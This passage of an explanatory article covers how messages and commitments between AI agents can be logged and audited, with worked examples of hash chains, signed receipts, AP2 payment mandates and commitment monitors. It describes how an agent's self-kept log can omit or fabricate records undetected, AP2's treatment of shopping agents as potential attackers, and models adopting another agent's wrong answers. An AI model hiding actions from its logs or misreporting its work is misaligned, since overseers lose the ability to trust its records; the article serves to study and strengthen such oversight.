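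The opposing view is that agents able to understand natural language no longer need formal message types. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), an early survey, credited natural language with making communication between agents much more efficient and easier for people to follow. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge this position and cite attempts to reduce the resources that such communication uses. One method cut the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by 28% to 73%, but developers have to repeat the resource-intensive optimisation for each new task.

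Even supporters of structure don't necessarily want FIPA's language back. In July 2025, Stefano Mariani, a researcher at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, complained on a mailing list of the W3C, the web standards body, that the new agent protocols were reinventing the wheel, and posted links to FIPA's specifications. Marro (2025), who co-wrote the paper with Wooldridge, recommended that paper in reply, but added that ontology-based languages "do not map well" to general-purpose agents that use natural language.

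Marro's distinction narrows the dispute. Ontologies were the part of the old languages that took the most effort, and language models can now do much of what ontologies were for. A performative is a single word from a short list, so adding one takes almost no effort. The Among Us study suggests that it would be worth adding, since two people could not reliably agree on which act a sentence performed, and neither could repeated runs of one model. If the sender attached a performative, an auditor would know which act the sender claimed to perform, though not whether the sender was sincere.

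## What must be recorded for messages between agents to be audited?

An auditor needs the full text of each message, the sender's signature, the name of the principal, proof of the sender's authority, a reference to the message it answers, its place in the sequence, and the definitions in force at the time. Both parties have to keep records, because an auditor can't tell from one party's log what that party left out. The standard fields of today's protocols cover only part of this, mainly the links between questions and answers.

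Suppose a company's agent buys 40 chairs from a furniture seller's agent. The seller's agent offers delivery by 12 June, but the chairs arrive on 20 June and the seller denies that there was ever a deadline. To settle the dispute, an auditor has to answer six questions about each message:

| Question | What the record needs | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | The sender's identifier and signature | Attribution |
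| For which principal? | The name of the person or company | Attribution |
| With what authority? | The permission, its limits and who granted it | Attribution |
| In what order? | A position that nobody can change unnoticed | Integrity |
| In reply to what? | A reference to the earlier message, and that message itself | Completeness |
| What did the receiver take it to mean? | The text, the definitions behind it and the receiver's response | Interpretability |

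A log has integrity if a reader can detect any later change to it, and it is complete if no message is missing. It is interpretable if a reader can still work out what each message meant when it was sent.

### Linking answers to questions

FIPA's message format had three fields for linking messages. Two of them, reply-with and in-reply-to, matched answers to questions, as they did in KQML. The third, conversation-id, was the same in every message in the same conversation.

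A2A, MCP and OpenTelemetry each have their own identifiers. OpenTelemetry is a standard for following a request through many programs. It records each step as a "span" with a start and end time, and gives all the spans of one request the same trace identifier.

| | FIPA-ACL | A2A | MCP | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which exchange is it part of? | conversation-id | Context and task identifiers | No standard field | Trace identifier |
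| What does it answer? | in-reply-to | The task identifier shows the job, not the message | The response repeats the request's identifier | Parent span identifier |
| What kind of act is it? | Performative | No field | Method name, such as "tools/call" | Name of the operation |
| Sender's signature on the message | No field | No field | No field | No field |

In A2A, an auditor can tell that the message "$3,000 is fine" belongs to the job of buying chairs, but not whether it accepts the seller's first offer or a revised one. FIPA-ACL's in-reply-to parameter would show which offer the message accepts.

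Most agents keep track of their conversations while they run, but an agent's owner can overwrite or delete this session state, so it is no substitute for a log. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classified nine protocols and found that all the agent-to-agent ones in its sample preserve session state.

OpenTelemetry is better at recording timing and which step caused which. Its main users are engineers looking for slow or failing programs, and they often keep only a sample of traces to save money, so the system may have discarded the particular offer an auditor is looking for. A trace identifier also doesn't identify a person or company. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the W3C's related standard for passing on trace identifiers as a possible basis for auditing,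 but says it would need additions for identity, delegation and authorization.

### Signatures and authority

The sender's software computes a digital signature from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that message and key. If the seller's agent signs its offer, nobody else can change 12 June to another date without invalidating the signature.

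This still doesn't show that the key belongs to the furniture seller, or that the seller allowed its agent to make offers. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes shared records for dealings between agents and businesses, built on the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. It warns that controlling an identifier on that network doesn't establish authority within an organisation.

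Kühlewind and Birkholz record authority as a chain. In their example, a user allows an agent to write to a calendar until 11 a.m. The record of each action lists the agent, the user it acted for, and this permission. When the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, another record lists both agents and the second agent's permission, which is limited to sending email until 10:30. For the chairs, the chain might run from a purchasing manager to the buyer's agent, with a limit of $4,000. An auditor could then see that an order for $3,000 was within the agent's authority.

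Linking records matters more in longer chains of agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

It also matters who wrote the proof of authority. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks what evidence would settle a single claim about an agent. Chan and colleagues (2024) study visibility into AI agents more broadly. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the firm's authorization server, which issues the permissions, has none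 that covers it. Zhao counts this as a violation of the firm's policy, because the policy requires a permission from the server and the confirmation came from the agent's own software.

### How a hash chain works

Signatures alone don't stop the seller from replacing its own messages in its own log, since it can sign the new versions too. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and in practice nobody can find a second text that gives it too. The seller's software builds the chain like this:

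1. It writes record 1, which contains the buyer's request, and computes its hash, 5c1e.
2. It writes record 2, which contains the offer and the hash 5c1e, and computes the hash of the whole record, a907.
3. It puts a907 into record 3, and continues in the same way.

| Record | Sender | Message | In reply to | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer's agent | request: a price for 40 chairs | – | – | 5c1e |
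| 2 | Seller's agent | offer: 40 chairs for $3,000, delivered by 12 June | 1 | 5c1e | a907 |
| 3 | Buyer's agent | accept | 2 | a907 | 31bd |
| 4 | Seller's agent | inform: the order is booked | 3 | 31bd | e46f |

These hashes are invented and much too short. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, uses 64-character hashes. It also requires each record to be written in one standard way, because two programs that put the same fields in a different order would get different hashes.

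An auditor checks the log by recomputing every hash. If the seller has changed 12 June to 21 June in record 2, that record's hash no longer matches a907, the value in record 3.

Record 4 is the last in the chain, so no later record contains its hash, and the seller could rewrite it without breaking the chain. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls the last record the most attractive target in an agent's log, because it holds the final verdict on whether a run succeeded. The seller could also change record 2 and recompute all the hashes after it. An outside witness that holds the latest hash, e46f, can expose both changes. According to *Bounded Loops*, the protection is only as strong as this witness. A copy of the hash in the operator's own terminal is weak evidence, while a countersignature from a service that the agent can't reach is much better.

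### Why one log is not enough

A hash chain protects only the records that somebody wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a hash-chained recorder for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Zhao proves that more signatures can't reveal whether an agent left a message out of its log. In one possible history, the seller's agent sent two messages and logged both. In another, it also sent a third and didn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, so any test that reads only the log must return the same result. "Complete" would be wrong in the second history and "incomplete" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe result is "undecidable". Signatures and a witness's copy of the latest hash don't help, because they would also be the same in both histories.

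Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

Some claims are much easier to settle than others. One signed message is enough to prove that a seller promised to deliver chairs by 12 June. To prove that the seller never promised the same chairs to anyone else, an auditor would need a record that was certain to include any such promise.

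### Deleting the offer

Suppose the seller wants to get rid of message 2, the only one that mentions the deadline. Both agents sign their messages, including the reference to the message they are answering. An outside witness receives the latest hash of the seller's log when the exchange ends. Whether a check catches the seller depends on how the seller goes about it:

| What the seller does | Hash chain | Witness's hash | Reference in message 3 | Buyer's copy |
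|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes record 2 | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Deletes record 2 and recomputes the later hashes | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Never logs message 2 | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Logs nothing after message 1 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

If the seller deletes record 2 and changes nothing else, record 3 still contains record 2's hash, a907, but the record now before it has the hash 5c1e. The witness's hash doesn't reveal the deletion, because record 4 hasn't changed. If the seller also recomputes the later hashes, the chain is consistent again but no longer ends in the witness's hash, e46f.

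The reference in message 3 detects more than either of these checks. The buyer's agent signed an acceptance "in reply to 2", and the seller can't forge a version without those words. FIPA and KQML used this field to match answers to questions, but if the sender signs it, it can also be used to check for missing messages.

Only the buyer's copy works in all four cases. It contains the offer with the seller's signature, which the buyer couldn't have forged. But the buyer also needs proof that the seller received the acceptance. Message 4 provides this proof, since the seller's agent signed it as a reply to message 3. Any signed reply can serve as a receipt, though it should preferably include a hash of the message it answers. The last message of an exchange has no reply, so it needs a separate receipt.

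Receipts also help when messages cross. If Bookie holds Alice's signed receipt for his cancellation, dated before her payment, she can't claim that she paid before she knew about it.

The buyer could have avoided much of the trouble by repeating the terms (40 chairs, $3,000, delivery by 12 June) in its acceptance. The seller would then have gained little by deleting the offer. FIPA's accept-proposal worked this way, since its content included the agreed action and the conditions of the agreement.

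### What receipts can't show

*Notarized Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's calls to online services. The service that receives a call signs a receipt and sends it to a log where the agent's owner can find it. This helps an owner who doesn't trust the agent's own account, but it still doesn't guarantee that the owner sees a receipt for every call. The log's operator can withhold receipts. If the log is empty, the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or used services that don't issue receipts.

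A third party can sometimes keep the record. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent witnesses that record every message on a channel and number them in order, so that a missing message leaves a gap in the numbering. A marketplace that carries its members' messages could do this, but it would have no record of a deal that two agents made over another channel.

Collusion is harder still, because two companies that fixed prices through their agents would both want to delete the evidence, and if they did, their logs would still match. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with operators who all collude, or with a service that refuses to record what happened.

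### Keeping the meaning with the message

The record of a message should include the version of the schema it used, or a hash of that version together with a copy that someone has promised to keep. Without it, an auditor can have every message and still not know what the parties agreed. Suppose a seller's offer contains the field "price: 3000". In version 1 of the seller's schema, the price includes delivery, and in version 2 it doesn't. If the log only links to the seller's current schema, an auditor who opens the link a year later may read the wrong version.

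*CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) builds this into a system for shared records. CoordX has no central server. Each record is a tree of signed entries, each with one parent, so an acceptance could sit directly under the offer it accepts. A short document called a type defines what the entries mean, which entries may follow which, and who has to act next. The record refers to its type by hash, so a changed type counts as a different one and nobody can alter the rules after the parties have joined.

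Each party applies the rules on its own computer, and two parties that hold the same entries and can read them will always get the same result. Hyland-Wood and colleagues contrast this with FIPA-ACL's reliance on mental states. In one example, several people must approve a document in a fixed order, and the rules reject any decision made out of turn. If two decisions appear under the same draft, CoordX shows the draft as "contended" rather than choosing between them.

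CoordX has limits that would matter in the dispute about the chairs. Its rules can't read a clock, so a party named in advance would have to post a signed entry saying that 12 June had passed. Some entries may never reach every party. If the rule that works out who must act next fails, the record shows that nothing is owed and gives no warning. A type can require a text field for delivery terms, but this doesn't settle what the agents meant by the words in it. CoordX has a working implementation, but the white paper contains no claims about its speed.

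The AT Protocol is a more established basis, since it already carries Bluesky's traffic. But *From Conversations to Commitments* notes that users can change their stored records and that the protocol doesn't guarantee a complete history. An auditor would need someone to have archived the old versions.

None of this shows how the receiver interpreted a message. An auditor usually can't inspect the receiver's model, so the best available evidence is what the receiver wrote and did next. A receipt could include the receiver's interpretation in structured form, such as "40 chairs, $3,000 in total, delivery by 12 June", which the sender could correct immediately. For messages in plain English, the log should also keep the earlier conversation and each agent's model version, because both can affect how an agent interprets a sentence.

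### Drafts at the IETF and NIST

Several proposals for agent logs are before the IETF, the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. The furthest along is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which an IETF working group has adopted and renamed. The July version from the IETF (2026) requires logs that reveal tampering. Each log must record at least:

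- the agent's verified identifier
- the user or system for which it acts, if there is one
- the tool or resource it wants to use
- the action requested, and whether the agent got permission
- the time, and an identifier that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of permission, and the reason

The list covers attribution well, but Zhao objects that it requires only the action, not its details. A log could comply by recording that the buyer's agent placed an order at 10:02, even if it left out the number of chairs and the price.

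Sharif's draft, which no working group has adopted, has twelve compulsory fields, including the hash of the previous record. It requires an agent's software to log a refusal before the action would have taken place, since a refusal logged afterwards doesn't prove that anything stopped the agent. Signatures are optional. The draft defines seven types of action, such as a tool call or a delegation, but none for an offer or a promise to another agent. It also favours recording hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs over recording the text. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a message someone else produces is genuine, but can't read the message if nobody kept it.

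The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. It invited comments until 2 April on a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) asked, among other things, how to audit agents and how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can later deny an action. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would examine logs that trace each action to an agent and then to the person who gave the agent permission.

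### The logging duty in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). This duty falls under Chapter III, Section 2, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. In July 2026 the EU postponed that section to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Sharif's draft still gives the old date of August 2026. Systems already on the market before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

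Article 12 would help little with the chairs. A purchasing agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, and the logging duty covers events in one system, not an exchange between two. The article requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but it lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as when someone used the system and who verified the results. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. International and European standards on AI logging were close to completion in September 2026 and may fill in some of the detail.

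### Privacy and volume

A log detailed enough to answer all six questions contains a lot of private information. Messages between agents can include addresses, budgets and medical needs, and a company may not want an auditor to see the prices it charges other customers. Sander and colleagues list privacy among the research gaps in agent protocols.

One remedy is to store the content separately from the proof. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a public log could hold only a hash of a conversation, while the parties keep the text. *aiAuthZ* (2026) stores the content in encrypted form and can later erase it without breaking the hash chain. But a plain hash of a short message like "accept" hides very little, because anyone can hash a few likely words and compare the results. After an erasure, the auditor knows that a message existed but not what it contained. Encryption can also lock out the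 rightful reader. In the system described in *Notarized Agents*, an owner who loses the private key loses access to all past receipts.

The volume of records is probably easier to handle. Telecom Italia's WANTS system generated about 300 events per second. If each event produced a 64-kilobyte record, the largest size Sharif recommends, the log would grow by about 1.7 terabytes a day, though most records would be far smaller. *Agent Flight Recorder* sets a target of less than a millisecond of added time per event.

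Reading the log takes more effort than storing it. Zhao recommends deciding in advance which claims an auditor will check and specifying, for each claim, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The company can then keep only the fields it needs. This saves space and protects privacy, but it works poorly for disputes nobody foresaw. For example, a seller who never expected to argue about delivery dates might not have kept them. Even a complete log can mislead an auditor if two agents give ordinary words a meaning that only they know.

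## How can commitments between agents be checked today?

A program called a monitor can check commitments between agents by keeping a table of who has promised what to whom, updating it after each event, and flagging any commitment not met by its deadline. The monitor needs a clear statement of each commitment and evidence that it was kept, but agents' messages often provide neither. New payment protocols supply signed evidence of what a customer approved and whether the payment went through, but they don't yet cover late deliveries.

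### A late delivery, step by step

Take the sale of 40 chairs again. The seller's agent offers them for $3,000, delivered by 12 June, and they arrive on 20 June. Suppose the offer stays open until 3 June and gives the buyer 14 days after delivery to pay. The two companies agree in advance what each event does to the table of commitments:

| Event | Reported by | Change to the table |
|---|---|---|
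| offer | Seller's agent | Adds the seller's commitment to deliver if the buyer accepts |
| accept | Buyer's agent | Makes the seller's commitment unconditional and adds the buyer's commitment to pay after delivery |
| reject | Buyer's agent | Releases the seller |
| withdraw | Seller's agent | Cancels the seller's commitment, unless the buyer has already accepted |
| delivery | Carrier | Discharges the seller's commitment if on time, and makes the buyer's unconditional |
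| payment | Bank | Discharges the buyer's commitment if on time |
| deadline | Clock | Marks an unmet commitment as violated, or an unanswered offer as expired |

For each event, the monitor then works through four steps:

1. It checks who sent the event and finds the event's type in the list.
2. It adds, cancels or releases a commitment if the list requires it.
3. It goes through the open commitments. If the event fulfils a commitment's condition, the debtor now owes the result unconditionally. If the event is the promised result, the commitment is discharged.
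4. It compares the remaining deadlines with the clock and marks any violation or expiry.

The sale of the chairs produces this table:

| Date | Event | Seller owes 40 chairs by 12 June | Buyer owes $3,000 within 14 days of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | offer | Conditional on acceptance by 3 June | – |
| 2 June | accept | Unconditional | Conditional on delivery |
| 12 June, midnight | deadline | Violated | Conditional on delivery |
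| 20 June | delivery | Violated, then performed 8 days late | Unconditional, due 4 July |
| 1 July | payment | Violated, then performed 8 days late | Discharged |

The monitor flags the violation eight days before the chairs arrive, without waiting for a complaint. The promise in FIPA's library to deliver a box had no deadline, so it would never have triggered step 4.

Whether an agent is committed to act depends on how the conditions are worded. Here the buyer must pay once the chairs are delivered, even if they arrive late. If the condition had been "delivered by 12 June", the buyer would now have 40 chairs without being committed to pay for them.

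The monitor can also record a violation that didn't happen. If the carrier delivered the chairs on 11 June but didn't send its record until 14 June, the table would wrongly show a violation for two days. A designer would therefore store both the date of an event and the date its record arrived. The monitor could mark the chairs as overdue on 12 June and wait a few more days before declaring a violation.

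### Tools for late and missing messages

A seller who hasn't received a payment message can't tell whether the buyer failed to send it or the network delayed it, as Chopra and colleagues point out in their 2025 description of tools for BSPL protocols. Their tool Mandrake lets a developer write a rule for such cases. In their example, the seller's agent sends the buyer up to five daily reminders of the shipment, stopping if the payment arrives. The reminders make a lost message a less plausible excuse, though they can't force the buyer to pay.

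The other tools help keep the monitor's input consistent. The program Tango tests a protocol before anyone uses it. In the flexible purchase described earlier, the buyer and seller can send and receive their three messages in 12 different complete sequences. Tango reduces these to one representative sequence and finishes each check in about a thousandth of a second. It also detects protocols that can never finish, such as the faulty version of the purchase, in which no message sets the shipping status.

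Kiko, the software between an agent and the network, stores every message the agent sends or receives, which is most of what a monitor needs. Chopra and colleagues give a short program for a buyer's agent. It runs at 5 p.m. every day and pays for each purchase whose shipment message has arrived. That message comes from the seller, so a cautious buyer would wait for the carrier's record before paying. To detect violations, developers still have to combine these tools with commitments, for example through Cupid.

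### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most developed system of checkable promises for today's agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards. AP2 works as an extension to A2A. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have also developed payment protocols for agents, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*.

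AP2 uses signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the customer is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The customer therefore approves mandates on a "trusted surface" that runs without a language model, such as a screen in a banking app. All checks on mandates must also run in deterministic code.

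What the customer signs depends on whether they are there to approve the purchase. If they are, the steps are:

1. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The customer sees this checkout on the trusted surface and approves it.
3. The merchant checks that the mandate contains the hash of the checkout it signed, and completes the sale.
4. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, each with the hash of the mandate it answers.

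If the customer is away, they approve conditions in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent must first state what it thinks the customer wants. Once it finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandate with its own key, and the merchant checks the purchase against the customer's conditions.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two conditions for the merchant to check: a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items with quantities. In one example, the customer will accept red or blue shoes and wants one pair of socks. An order for red shoes and socks passes, but an order for both the red and blue shoes fails.

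The merchant's signature is a promise. The documentation says that by signing the cart, the merchant signals that it will fulfil it. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, which AP2 is designed to work with, the customer's platform signs a copy of the checkout that already includes the merchant's signature. UCP thereby ties both sides to the same terms. The outcome of a dispute depends on whether those terms cover it:

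| Complaint | Evidence in AP2 | Does it settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| "I never approved this." | Signed checkout mandate | Usually |
| "I was charged more than the agreed price." | Merchant's signed checkout and the payment mandate | Yes |
| "My agent bought the wrong shoes." | The customer's conditions and the final checkout | Only if the conditions excluded those shoes |
| "The shoes came three weeks late." | Merchant's signed checkout | Only if it contains a delivery date |

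The last complaint would fail in AP2's example, the sale of a $199 pair of gold sneakers. The signed checkout contains "Standard Shipping" and "30-day returns" but no delivery date, and the merchant's receipt shows only that the checkout succeeded, not that the shoes arrived. AP2 doesn't fix the contents of the checkout, so a merchant could add a delivery date, and developers can define new conditions such as a latest delivery date. Proof of delivery would still have to come from elsewhere.

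The first row includes "usually" because AP2 lets a merchant accept a signature from a trusted provider of shopping agents in place of one from the customer's own key. In the gold sneakers example, the key that signs the customer's conditions is labelled as the agent provider's. The same company may also run the trusted surface. With the provider's signature, the merchant can prove that the provider vouched for the customer's approval, which protects the merchant well but gives the customer less protection against the provider.

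AP2's specification omits several matters, including how to resolve disputes, how long to keep mandates, and how one shopping agent can delegate to another. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is working on part of this. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo is developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to see what the customer authorised an agent to do.

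### Commitments between language models

*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) surveys several recent proposals that bring commitments into conversations between language models. They include systems with typed certificates for commitments, messages handled as transactions, and protocols that agents negotiate in writing. Liu objects that these systems don't deal with agents that belong to different people. Two other 2026 proposals concern human approval. HDP ties a person's authorisation to one session and records each handover from agent to agent, while CHEQ has a person confirm an agent's decision before it takes effect.

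One of them, G2CP, comes with substantial experiments. Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026), in *G2CP*, replace free text between agents with queries on a shared knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. Each message has a performative, as in FIPA-ACL, and most performatives come with both a commitment and a way to check it:

| Message from A to B | Commitment | Check |
|---|---|---|
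| REQUEST | B will run the query and return the result or an error | Run the query again and compare |
| INFORM | The data that A sends are in the graph | Run the original query again |
| QUERY | B will say truthfully whether the query finds anything | Run the query again |
| UPDATE | B will make the change if it is valid | Look at the updated graph |

The test of G2CP used 500 synthetic questions about repairing a hydraulic press, such as what causes a grinding noise at 1,200 revolutions per minute. It compared four systems that used the same language models and the same graph of 1,247 items and 3,892 links. In three systems, several agents worked together, communicating in free text in the first, JSON (a common structured format) in the second and G2CP in the third. In the fourth, one agent did all the work.

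| | Free text | JSON | Single agent | G2CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 67% | 74% | 71% | 90% |
| Claims without support in the graph | 23% | 18% | 14% | 2% |
| Failures caused by miscommunication | 31% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning steps verifiable from the log | 42% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

G2CP also used 768 tokens per question for messages between agents, compared with 2,847 for free text. Ben Khaled and Monticolo then collected 25 real cases from two manufacturers and dropped four on which the expert technicians couldn't agree. G2CP found the correct diagnosis in 18 of the remaining 21 cases, and free text in 11. G2CP's three failures involved a modified part that wasn't in the graph, a fault nobody had seen before, and the description "intermittent noise", which was too vague to match anything.

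These results are good evidence that precise messages reduce misunderstandings. They are weaker evidence about commitments, because the experiments measured answer quality, not how often a check caught an agent breaking a commitment. The single agent's log was fully verifiable too, so G2CP mainly avoids a problem created by splitting work between agents.

G2CP's checks work because all of its commitments concern one graph database. An auditor who has the graph as it was at the time can rerun an old query, but can't rerun a physical delivery. The checks don't protect against errors in the graph itself. Technicians corrected 127 errors before the tests, and an agent that repeated one would have kept its commitment while giving a false answer. A REQUEST also commits the receiver whether or not it agrees. This is acceptable among agents with one owner, but a competitor would not accept it.

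Liu's own proposal is for agents with different owners. Its basic unit, which Liu calls a civilization, consists of a person, a permanent ledger, and whichever agents currently act on that ledger. Routine information needs only the sender's signature. A change to a commitment, such as a new deadline or a statement that the debtor has delivered, is settled only once both sides sign it. If they disagree, both people receive a single report of the differences.

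Silence doesn't count as consent under Liu's rules. If the other side neither signs nor objects within an agreed time, the proposal stays on record as unanswered and goes to the people concerned. This prevents a buyer from inventing a promise by the seller. But a late seller can also refuse to sign a statement that it is late, and a person then has to deal with the case. The monitor in the chair example avoids this delay because both sides agreed beforehand that a missed deadline counts as a violation. Liu has a working system for one person's agents, but the part that connects different people is still a design.

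### Promises in vague language

Suppose the seller's agent had written "we should be able to get the chairs to you early next week". A language model could record this as a commitment to deliver by Tuesday, but the message might equally be an estimate. A monitor that relies on such guesses will sometimes report that a seller broke a promise the seller never made.

The best available answer is for the agents to agree on what a message means before anyone relies on it. The buyer's agent can send back its interpretation in structured form, like the receipts described earlier, and the monitor adds a commitment only after the seller's agent signs it. AP2 similarly requires an agent to repeat back the customer's wishes. If the seller declines to sign, the buyer at least learns before ordering that there is no firm date.

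Some terms remain vague even in a structured form. A contract for chairs "in good condition" needs either a test, such as no visible damage on arrival, or a named person to decide. If the parties provide neither, the monitor should pass the question to a person instead of giving a verdict.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

In the chair example, the carrier reports the delivery and the bank reports the payment. The debtor's own report isn't enough, for the same reason that A2A's COMPLETED state isn't. The parties should therefore name the source of evidence in the commitment, for example "delivered by 12 June according to the carrier's record". This settles whose record counts, though the parties can still dispute whether that record is correct.

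AP2 lets agents check payment commitments reasonably well, because the payment processor issues the receipt, not the customer. Deliveries are harder to check. A carrier can confirm that it left a pallet at the warehouse, but not that the boxes contained 40 undamaged chairs. Sellers commonly give the buyer a few days to inspect the goods and object. A buyer could object dishonestly, so valuable deliveries might justify an independent inspection.

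A second signature is useful only if the signing agent has checked the facts. Liu tested how readily one leading model accepts another agent's conclusion, using 53 questions and 1,908 trials. When the model saw a wrong answer first and could only search the web, it adopted that answer in 54.2% of trials. The rate was 4.2% when it could also open web pages and run code. When the model had to record its own answer before reading the wrong one, the rate was 31.6%.

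Liu treats the findings as exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed and the prompts differed in length. Liu also chose questions that the model couldn't answer from memory, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks. Even so, a buyer's agent confirming a delivery should have access to the carrier's record, and ideally consult it before reading the seller's claim.

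### When a model labels its message wrongly

Labels such as "offer" let a monitor track commitments, but a language model may choose the wrong label. The seller's agent might label the sentence "we will deliver by 12 June" as "inform", and the monitor would then add no commitment. The opposite mistake is more expensive, because a buyer's agent that labels a question about price as "accept" could commit its owner to paying $3,000.

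A second model can compare each label with the text and ask the sender to confirm the label when the two don't seem to match. A mismatch it reports doesn't prove the label is wrong, because the second model can be as inconsistent as the one that labelled the *Among Us* statements.

Software can prevent some errors. With Kiko, for example, a buyer's agent can't accept an offer that it hasn't received. Software can also require an acceptance to include the item, price and delivery date, which makes it harder to send one by accident. The parties need a rule for the remaining errors. The simplest is that a message's label is binding and the sender bears any loss from its own model's mistakes, since the receiver can't prevent them. Spending limits, like those in a payment mandate, then cap the loss.

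### The agent or its principal

The table should list the furniture company, not its agent, as the debtor, because an agent has no money to refund and its owner can delete it. The law already takes this view, according to Liu. A US model statute of 1999 describes an electronic agent as "a tool of the person" who uses it, and a federal law of 2000 attributes contracts made by such agents to the person they bind. A 2024 model law from the UN's trade law commission confirms the principle for today's autonomous systems. A European proposal to give machines legal personhood failed after many experts opposed it.

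The record should still include the agent's identifier, so the company can tell which of its programs made the promise. The buyer also needs to know whether that agent had permission. In Liu's design, the company signs a statement of what each agent may do, and others judge a promise by the statement in force when it was made. If an agent that may sell up to $5,000 of furniture signs an order for $50,000, the company can honour or reject the order, because the buyer should have checked the limit.

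Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, whereas one agent now often divides a job among agents from different companies. Suppose the furniture seller's agent books a van through a courier's agent, and the van never comes. The table can contain two commitments, one from the seller to the buyer and one from the courier to the seller. The buyer then has a claim against the seller, who can pursue the courier. The buyer only has to deal with the seller, unless the seller transferred its commitment to the courier with the buyer's consent.

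### Does naming someone responsible change behaviour?

An auditor can use a debtor's name to assign blame, but naming debtors would be more valuable if it also made agents more careful. The closest evidence on whether it does comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same Claude model.

In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't meet both. A single agent usually put more weight on catching cases. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, a team of one manager and eight programmers caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with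 two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two.

The researchers ran each version about 30 times per model. The table shows how much each change improved on the ordinary team, estimated across all five models:

| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |
| Group chat for the team | 13 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
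| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 |

Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, nor did having agents review each other's work. Ordinary teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the problems they found. Teams with a safety lead tested and repaired the program much as a single agent did, and these changes in testing and repair accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement.

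The safety lead was less reliable on a second task, a program for recommending news articles. It helped with some models and not others, and only combining it with a written specification worked fairly consistently. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 above the level of a single agent.

Making every programmer responsible failed, which supports giving each commitment one clear owner instead of making a whole team vaguely responsible for it. For example, a furniture company whose agents handle sales, stock and shipping could assign one of them to make sure each order arrives on time.

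The study by Srinivasan and colleagues doesn't show that a name in a debtor field would have the same effect as the safety lead. The safety lead was an agent with explicit instructions and the power to change any file in the project, while a debtor field names a company that may not have told any of its agents about the promise. The study also covered only cooperative teams working for one owner, whose agents made no promises to outsiders and had no reason to break any. A seller that profits from delivering late already knows it is the debtor, so the field would tell it nothing new.

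### From a violation to a remedy

The monitor's verdict on 12 June doesn't speed up delivery of the chairs. Someone still has to decide how the seller should compensate the buyer for the delay and make the seller do it.

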